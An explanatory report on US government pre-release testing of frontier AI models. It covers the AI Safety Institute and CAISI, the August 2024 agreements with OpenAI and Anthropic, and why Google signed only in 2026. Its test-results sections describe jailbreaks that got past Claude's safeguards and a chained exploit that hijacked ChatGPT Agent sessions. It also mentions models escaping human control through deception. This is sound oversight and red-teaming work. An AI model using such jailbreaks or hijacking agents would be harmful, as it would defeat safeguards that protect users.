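# Google and US government testing of Gemini models: the AI Safety Institute and its successor CAISI

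## The US testing body and what Google had promised before August 2024

The US government has had a body for testing advanced AI models since late 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their new models before release, but Google announced no such agreement. *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (2026), a blog post, reports that the testing body announced an agreement with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 5 May 2026, that same week, along with agreements with Microsoft and xAI. There is little public record of actual government tests of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The agreement doesn't show that any tests took place, though some may have been run without their results being published.

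The body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans in June 2025 to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which NIST abbreviates as CAISSI on its page.

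### Why test a model before release

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company examines an AI model before the company releases it to the public. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They might ask the model for help with a pathogen, or have it look for security flaws in software, and see how far it gets. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order President Biden issued that October, defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developer.

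The same order listed three dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the order's definition even if its maker released it with safeguards against their use. This makes sense because safeguards can fail, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model can do.

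On 31 July 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, roughly why a government should do this work when companies already want their products to be safe. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly called addressing risks to national security and public safety "a pretty core government function" and pointed to the government's existing expertise. The defense and intelligence agencies know about cyberattacks, and the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Energy know about biological risks. Some of that knowledge is classified, so a company can't simply hire people who have it or use it in its own tests. Kelly also complained mildly that laboratories, research institutions and nonprofits were all producing different standards, and wanted one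 "gold standard" to replace them.

There is also the plain matter of independence. A developer that grades its own model has a product launch riding on the grade.

Companies still have reasons to hesitate, of which secrecy is the best documented. An unreleased model is among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and every outsider with access is another possible leak. This was still a concern in June 2026, when President Trump's executive order on early government access, published in the Federal Register, made that access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider risk. Delay presumably matters too, because a rival may release first during testing. And if a company releases a model after a government tester has documented a danger, that document may later become evidence against it in court.

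### An institute that had to ask

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, and told NIST to help make testing environments available. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute that week, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at an AI safety summit in Britain. The institute was to carry out the department's duties under the order, focusing on evaluating the most advanced models. Raimondo picked Kelly to run it, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly had worked on the order at the White House.

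These tasks did not allow the institute to demand a model, so it needed the developer's consent for access to an unreleased one. Kelly told Allen that the institute was "not a regulatory organization", and she presented this as an advantage in a field that moves fast. The institute could write guidance and hope that others would rely on it. Allen imagined a bank's technology chief negotiating with Google or Microsoft and asking whether they followed the institute's draft guidance on misuse. Kelly agreed that this was the idea.

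Kelly said at the same event that the institute had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. ("Frontier" models are the most capable models of the day.) She named no companies and cited no document. Four weeks later, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced written agreements with only Anthropic and OpenAI and called them the first of their kind. So if Kelly was including Google, its commitment was probably looser, such as a private assurance or the general pledges it had already made in public.

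The order did contain one compulsory element, which ran through a different office. It invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defense, and had the Commerce Secretary require reports from companies developing large models with dangerous potential. A company had to describe:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
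- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them
- the results of the model's red-team tests, and what the company had done about them

Until the department set more detailed criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, meaning tightly connected machines in one data center with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the general training threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

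This duty covered any company developing such a model, including Google, but it is unclear whether Google ever had to report under it. Kelly said in July 2024 that most models on the market had used up to about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of the reports, had not yet finished its rules. She added that the government would keep the reports confidential, so Google could have filed one without the public knowing. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Even a complete report would only have described the tests to the government, without giving it access to the model.

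### What Google had pledged

Google and six other companies accepted voluntary commitments from the Biden administration on 21 July 2023, as the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments, three of which concern testing.

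The first commitment is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", in areas including biological, chemical and cyber risks. The red-teaming is to include "drawing on independent domain experts" and applies to all major public releases within scope. The second commits companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The sixth commits them to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they ran, so far as disclosure is responsible.

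The White House commitments do not mention government testers. Each company chooses its own independent experts, who could be university biologists or paid contractors. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. They also leave unclear whether outsiders can test the final version of a model before release, and how a bad result would affect that release.

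The scope is also ambiguous. The commitments on particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, any later model that clearly beat GPT-4 was covered. If it means the time of each new model's release, a Gemini model that only matched a rival's latest would not be covered. The first reading seems more natural given the named examples, but the wording allows either.

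In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Japan's foreign ministry hosts. Kelly remarked on its likeness to the White House commitments, and the two lists of risks are very similar. The code is firmer on timing, calling for "independent external testing measures" alongside internal ones at several points in a model's life and "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Under the code, developers should also share relevant information with public authorities, "as appropriate", in a way that protects intellectual property. But the code is guidance that organizations "may endorse", and it doesn't list those that did. It is evidence of what the G7 governments wanted from companies like Google, but is not by itself a promise by Google.

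The pledge with most to offer on the government's role came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organizations agreed to it, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has Google on the list. The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to assess their models' risks before deployment. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Governments come in at four places:

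- In assessing risk, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent evaluators or by their home governments.
- They should set their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate".
- What they cannot publish they should still share, in more detail, with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".
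- They will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The document defines an organization's home government as the government of the country where the organization has its headquarters. Google's home government is therefore that of the United States, even though Google DeepMind has its main office in London.

These commitments are the closest Google had come by August 2024 to promising government testing, but they fall well short of that promise. A company could meet the duty to share information by providing a written summary of its own results. How much it should share was an open question. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses it for the stage before training begins. A company could also meet the duty to explain by answering that governments take no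 part in its testing. That duty still gives reason to expect some kind of public answer from Google.

### Google in the consortium

Google also joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST launched on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, but this was not an agreement on testing. NIST (2024) lists Google among the founding participants, along with Bank of America, the New York Public Library and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

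The list is broad because of the terms of entry. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST opened membership to any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and promised to select among complete applications on a first come, first served basis. Members signed a cooperative research agreement and paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. They were to develop guidelines, benchmarks, testing environments and red-teaming methods.

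The notice lists models among the contributions a member could make, but it does not require members to supply one, released or unreleased. The consortium would also be a poor setting for a secret model, because NIST wrote that its work would be "open and transparent" and told applicants to keep proprietary information out of their letters. After renaming the group in May 2026, NIST made the limit on its own role explicit. The statement that members may now use in public, reproduced in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". That wording dates from 2026 and may not have been in the contract Google first signed, but it is broadly consistent with the 2023 notice.

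The membership list is better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also on it in February 2024, and the institute still needed a separate written agreement with each of them that August to get access to their models before release.

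## The August 2024 agreements and Google's absence from them

### What NIST announced

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. Such a memorandum sets out how two parties will cooperate, usually without legal penalties for backing out. NIST said each agreement gave the institute access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to send each company feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute, the British government's testing body (called the AI Security Institute since February 2025).

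According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, 16 companies had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments by August 2024, but the new agreements went further by letting the government itself review the models.

Much of what would matter in practice is missing from the announcement. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted three weeks later that the full agreements were not public, and they do not appear to have become so since. Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley, found no enforcement mechanism in the press release and no consequences for a company that disregards the results. NIST had not defined what kind of finding would call for action either. The announcement also leaves these questions open:

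- how far a model has to improve on the last one to count as a "major new model"
- how many days or weeks before release the institute gets it
- whether testers also get a reduced-safeguard version, meaning one with its refusals and filters weakened or removed
- who decides whether the public sees the results
- how long the agreement lasts, and how either side can end it

The missing timing is perhaps the most serious gap, since a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still have given access before release. Anthropic and OpenAI later renegotiated the terms of their memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

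Both companies praised the arrangement at the time. In Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, hoped for a framework the rest of the world could build on. Clark had sounded less sure in April, when, according to Haven, he told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

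### Statements about Google

NIST did not mention Google in the announcement, and some of the news coverage hardly did either. The Reuters story *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (Varghese, 2024) mentioned Google's parent company, Alphabet, only as a backer of Anthropic. Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models*, published the same day, described Google as "notably absent from such agreements". Neowin saw no access problem with Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download. But downloading gives government testers access to a model only after its release.

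Around the time OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements, a Google spokesperson told the technology site Engadget that the company was in discussions with the institute and would share more when it could. The source for this remark is InfoKomputer's *Tingkatkan Keamanan, OpenAI dan Anthropic Kompak Berbagi Model AI*, an Indonesian report that cites Engadget, so the gist is more certain than the wording.

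Kelly said in the announcement that the two agreements were "just the start". She may have had other companies in mind, though she did not say so. In her interview with Allen on 31 July, she expected testing to begin within months and agreed with him that it would happen that year. According to the CSIS transcript, she also said the commitments she had claimed from developers came from "the White House voluntary commitments, the G-7". If she was counting Google, she was probably relying on a generous reading of these public pledges rather than a private assurance.

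She could have pointed to something firmer from November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Google and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others there in accepting a role for governments in testing. According to Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the plan was for government agencies in ten countries, including the United States, and in the EU to test next-generation models before and after deployment. On government testing, this goes further than the Seoul commitments that Google accepted six months later. But it settled only the principle, and the institute still needed a particular model by a particular date, on terms that the company's lawyers and security staff could accept.

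Neither Google nor Kelly seems to have commented publicly on the talks in the months after August 2024. NIST did not announce an agreement with Google until May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### What signing led to

The agreements quickly led to tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the announcement, and the American and British institutes had already tested it. They published their findings on 19 November in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. This was the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel pre-release tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of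 OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December. Both models are long outdated, but the tests are still useful examples of what the institute did with access that Google had not publicly agreed to give.

The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 in the same areas except safeguards. They had a "limited period" of access to each model before its release, but did not say how many days. Each institute ran its own tests, and they shared their first findings with the company before it released the model. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after the launch and the o1 results after thirteen days. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the results.

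According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff at the two institutes first ran preliminary versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments and ran the full set.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, which means that it could use software tools and take a series of steps toward a goal:

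1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of all steps so far.
2. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to run.
3. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and added the output to the record.

This loop continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. For other tests the model answered questions, or an expert watched it work and probed its limits. These are the main scores, each beside that of the best earlier model that the institutes ran for comparison:

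| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

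The 40 American challenges come from Cybench, a public collection of hacking competition problems that require finding and exploiting a security flaw. The first human team to solve each challenge took less than ten minutes on some and many hours on others. Sonnet's 32.5% amounts to 13 solved challenges, against 14 for the best comparison model. o1 solved 18. In the o1 test, each model had ten tries at every challenge and needed only one success. Averaged over single tries, o1's success rate was 35%, against 30% for the best comparison model.

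Even o1's larger lead of 10 points is only a little larger than the uncertainty in its own score. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) estimated the uncertainty of a score by dividing its standard deviation across the tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For a score of 45% on 40 pass-or-fail tasks, this gives √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08, or about 8 percentage points. The case for o1 is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

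NIST's web summary and the technical report give different figures for o1's British hacking result. The summary gives o1 36% on "cybersecurity apprentice"-level tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model, while the report gives it 46%, level with that model. At least one of them is presumably wrong.

Comparing scores between the two tests is also risky. In November, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% at improving machine-learning models. NIST lists it among the comparison models for o1 in December, but the best score from a comparison model on this kind of task was 49%. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that part or they changed the setup.

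The American institute tested Sonnet on biology with multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set covering practical research tasks. Without tools, Sonnet scored significantly below human experts in every category except questions about tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 also did better with such tools. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings for either model.

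Sonnet did worst in the tests of its safeguards. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and in most cases they got past the safeguards. The British institute also used jailbreaks of its own and routinely got around the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. A similar test of o1 would have been hard to interpret, because the version that OpenAI supplied lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

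Other agencies also helped the American institute test o1. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology. Kelly had said in July that the government could offer this kind of expertise.

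Both institutes warned against taking the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or fit for release. They called the findings preliminary, and several of the limits they listed suggest that the scores were too low. Users with more time would probably find better ways to work with the models. The testers had spent far less on each task than a human doing it would have cost. The version of o1 they tested made errors in using tools and formatting its output, which they could only partly fix. But they had tuned their software for Sonnet, which may have exaggerated its lead over the comparison models. They planned longer tests of Sonnet after release.

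So a company that signed risked some embarrassment from what was published, and it got no government endorsement to advertise. Nothing in the published terms indicates that the institute could have stopped a release.

### The October memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, the Biden administration told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. The institute already had agreements with two developers, so it could meet this minimum without Google, though it was also free to ask Google for a model.

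The following month, the institute launched the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of US agencies that tests AI models for national security risks. Companies supply the models but are not members, so a membership list would not show whether Google took part. The o1 work shows that agencies were helping with tests by then, though NIST did not mention the taskforce in its summary of that work. It is unclear whether the memorandum or the taskforce led to any contact with Google.

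### Possible reasons for Google's absence

Neither Google nor the institute seems to have publicly explained why Google did not sign in 2024, so any account of the reasons is partly guesswork, though some guesses fit the evidence better than others.

The explanation that fits the evidence worst is that Google was unwilling to let governments test its models at all. Google had accepted the idea at Bletchley and said in August 2024 that it was in discussions, and Google DeepMind did sign in 2026. According to Haven, Google DeepMind had also kept its pledge to the UK institute by June 2024, when it was uncertain whether OpenAI had ever given the institute access before a release. If Google had objected to government testing in principle, one would expect OpenAI to have the clearer record of cooperating with the UK institute.

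The best evidence of reluctance comes from a year later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers a letter criticizing Google over the safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. One of the lawmakers' objections was that Google had refused to confirm whether government agencies such as the UK institute had taken part in testing. This is evidence that Google did not like to discuss government tests, but it could still have allowed them. Google may have been willing to have its models tested but objected to a particular term, such as letting the institute publish results. That is conjecture, because nothing public indicates what terms Google was offered. The Sonnet report, with its successful jailbreaks, would have given a cautious company a reason to worry about publication, but it came out almost three months after Google's rivals had signed.

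Google may also have relied on the British institute, and there is more evidence for this. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, from late 2025, describes two years of collaboration that included testing frontier models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* had announced earlier in 2024 that the two governments would develop tests together and share information. Under that arrangement, the UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, and passed the results to its American counterpart, according to FedScoop. If it did the same with a Gemini model, which no public source confirms, the American institute would have learned something about Gemini without any agreement with Google.

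Google DeepMind's statements are compatible with such a preference. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) called for a common, global approach to frontier AI safety. It wanted to avoid duplicate national testing regimes, and it welcomed the joint approach of the American and British institutes. It might well have hoped that one government's tests would satisfy both governments.

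Google's work with the UK institute may have made an American agreement less urgent, but it probably doesn't explain Google's absence by itself. Anthropic had also worked with the UK institute, and it still signed with the American one. Google was in discussions with the American institute too, which is hard to explain if it considered British testing enough. The UK institute also didn't always get access before release. Google said it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after the model was out.

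The American institute could also have tested a Google model in 2024 without announcing any agreement. It needed only the company's consent, and Kelly had spoken in July as if the existing pledges were enough to begin. The lack of a published result is weak evidence against this, because testers can withhold results, as the British did with biology. Still, there is no positive evidence of such a test. In their Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI tied their plans for further testing to what their agreements with companies allowed, which suggests that they saw written agreements as the normal basis for access. In May 2026 NIST called its agreement with Google DeepMind "new". In the same announcement it also wrote of "expanded collaborations", which could hint at earlier work with Google but could just as well mean that more companies had joined.

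The best-supported explanation for Google's absence in August 2024 is that its talks were unfinished, because Google itself said it was in talks. It is less clear why they did not finish. Haven listed practical problems that any such agreement would face: giving the government secure access, fitting tests into a company's release schedule, and protecting trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same problems and signed, so these problems can explain Google's absence only if they were worse for Google. They may have been, though this is also a guess, because Google builds Gemini into products used by very large numbers of people, and more of the company may have needed to agree before an outsider could see an unreleased model.

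The change of government is a more likely cause than ordinary delays for at least part of the twenty months between Google's statement and the agreement of May 2026. Biden left office less than five months after Google said it was in discussions, and Google's negotiators then had to deal with an institute whose future was in doubt.

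## How the institute became CAISI in 2025

### From the repeal to the new name

The Commerce Department had set up the institute to carry out Biden's AI order, so when Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, it became unclear what the new administration wanted from the institute. The repeal did not abolish it, as Fortune (2025) noted a month later. Kelly left on 5 February. In a farewell LinkedIn post, reported in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she said she was confident the institute's "future is bright".

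Vice President JD Vance made the administration's priorities clearer on 11 February at the AI summit in Paris. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to CyberScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Neither remark was about the AI Safety Institute itself, but they are unlikely to have reassured its staff.

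A week later, on 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs very soon, and that this would gut the institute. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were presumably still on probation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of firings at up to about 500, though some of its sources said that officials had not yet settled the scope. Fortune put NIST's total staff at about 3,400 and judged the institute "effectively done for".

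The cuts that followed in early March were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025), 42 of them from the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies. None of the 73 were technical staff. It is unclear how many, if any, came from the institute, but its scientists and engineers evidently kept their jobs in that round. The institute therefore still had a working test team in June, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced his plans for the team.

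### The old mandate and the new one

Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025 in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute was never a regulator, so the complaint fits Biden's broader AI policy better than the institute's work. The body stayed inside NIST and kept its basic job of testing models.

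Two official texts from 2024 set out the earlier mandate. One is the strategic vision that Commerce Secretary Raimondo released that May, which rested on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The other is Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which went into much more detail on testing. This is how they compare with Lutnick's statement:

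| Subject | The institute in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | "Evaluate and enhance" American AI innovation while keeping systems secure |
| Risks to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other risks as appropriate | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
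| Rights and social harms | Privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, as appropriate | No mention |
| Foreign models | No separate testing task | Assess rivals' models, their spread, and possible backdoors or foreign influence |
| Role with industry | Main government contact for developers on voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Basis for access | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
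| Timing of tests | Before and after release | No mention |
| Work abroad | Build a network of AI safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards |

The clearest cut is to rights and social harms. The list of named risks also no longer includes system autonomy, a model's ability to act without human direction. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behavior by itself or automate the building of other models that could. CAISI can still test for this, because the words "such as" mark the listed risks as examples. Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but he seems to be warning against spending much time on dangers that nobody has yet seen.

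The main addition to the institute's work was testing foreign models. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of rivals and look for hidden malicious behavior in foreign systems that Americans might use. CAISI can do this work without an agreement with an American company, at least where the foreign models are free to download.

Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers, and testing had always been voluntary, so neither feature of CAISI was new. Unlike the memorandum, Lutnick's statement did not mention testing before release, which is the point that matters most for Google.

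Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, presented the move as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name reflected a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. Carvao seems right about the stated purpose, and the table supports his view. But the practical terms matter more to a company deciding whether to hand over a model, and MacKenzie's description fits those terms better.

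### CAISI in the AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. It had drawn more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The White House gave CAISI a part in a surprisingly large number of its recommendations:

- lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
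- assess security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems, including in critical infrastructure
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate
- help other federal agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods
- help write security standards for data centers that handle sensitive government work
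- support research on interpretability (how models work inside), on keeping AI systems under human control, and on resistance to attack
- help prepare the government's response to AI failures and attacks
- recruit leading AI researchers, as other agencies were also to do

The White House justified the first task by arguing that, because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will have later. On this view, the government tests American models partly to learn what it will face from others, so the tests are useful even if the developers' own safeguards are excellent.

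The research task also weakens the impression that Lutnick had dropped autonomy, since keeping AI systems under human control is much the same concern. However, the task calls for research on the subject and does not require CAISI to test for it before a release.

These were recommendations to agencies, and none of CAISI's tasks obliged a company to supply a model. But they gave CAISI a stronger reason to seek Google's cooperation, because it could hardly claim to understand the national security risks of American frontier models without access to Gemini before its public release.

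### What continued for OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute kept testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as it became CAISI. Both companies described this work on 12 September 2025. Their accounts are more about finding and fixing weaknesses than about scoring the models' abilities, which was the main subject of the institute's 2024 reports.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the design, and in July they tested the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. They at first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. Then they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's computer session and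 impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and the British institute tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to catch jailbreaks. They tested several versions, some before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one jailbreak worked across many kinds of harmful request, Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

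Anthropic also answers, at least for its own case, a question that NIST left open in August 2024. It gave government testers models at every level of protection, including versions with no safeguards, along with internal documents and the filters' live scores. The testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then try it against stronger protections, up to the full defenses.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking responsible, and Anthropic mostly does not separate the American findings from the British ones. But the OpenAI case is specific enough to show that CAISI's staff could find a serious flaw that the developer had missed. They found it after release, so early access is not the only benefit of such agreements.

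NIST confirmed the work in a short notice on 25 September, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The notice contained no findings of its own and referred readers to the two companies' posts. The TRAINS Taskforce also continued, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

Google does not appear to have published anything comparable about work with CAISI in 2025. NIST named only OpenAI and Anthropic in its notice, and the UK AI Security Institute pointed only to those two companies' accounts. Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened that other AI developers are also working with these government bodies". Those developers could include Google, but the statement would be true even if Google had worked only with the UK institute, since OpenAI worked with CAISI.

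### What Google asked for

On 13 March 2025, before Lutnick recast the institute, Google sent the new administration its policy requests in response to the White House's call for comments on the coming Action Plan. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) adopted the new political tone. The company quoted Vance's Paris speech with approval and wrote that policymakers had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

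It nevertheless asked for government testing. Google called it "particularly valuable" for the US government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where it has unique expertise, and gave as examples national security, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on four things:

- voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks
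- guidelines for security and for "responsible scaling", which generally means tightening safeguards as models become more capable
- research on safety benchmarks and on ways to reduce risks
- help in building a private industry of AI evaluators

Google made these requests in the international policy section of its comments because it wanted "home government" testing to become an international norm. Under that norm, a developer would work with its own government on narrow, scientifically rigorous assessments, and other countries would accept the results. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". Without such a norm, a company that sells in dozens of countries might face dozens of tests, and Google warned against foreign governments requiring "duplicative pre-deployment testing" as a condition of entering their markets.

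Google, however, had announced no testing agreement with the US government. If it wanted other countries to accept American test results for Gemini, it would eventually need American tests of Gemini. The proposal therefore gave Google a commercial reason to reach an agreement even before CAISI existed.

Google asked the administration to support standards already widely adopted by industry, such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. It wanted NIST to continue its work on standards and frontier security, and the government to work with companies on common protocols for the most capable systems. It opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Google was writing about legal requirements, not the institute's voluntary reports, but the similar concern makes it a little more plausible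 that publication was a difficult point in its earlier talks with the institute.

Google asked Congress and the administration to override state laws on frontier models in favor of one national framework, but it did not ask for a single federal contact. It named the department and NIST but not the AI Safety Institute, possibly because the institute's survival was in doubt that month.

### Did the new mandate make it easier for Google to sign?

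Lutnick's statement in June matched much of what Google had requested in March. CAISI would conduct voluntary evaluations focused on national security and argue against burdensome regulation abroad. The statement did not include Google's requests for safety benchmarks and for other countries to accept American tests. The overlap is weak evidence that Google influenced the mandate, since so much of it fits what the administration wanted anyway.

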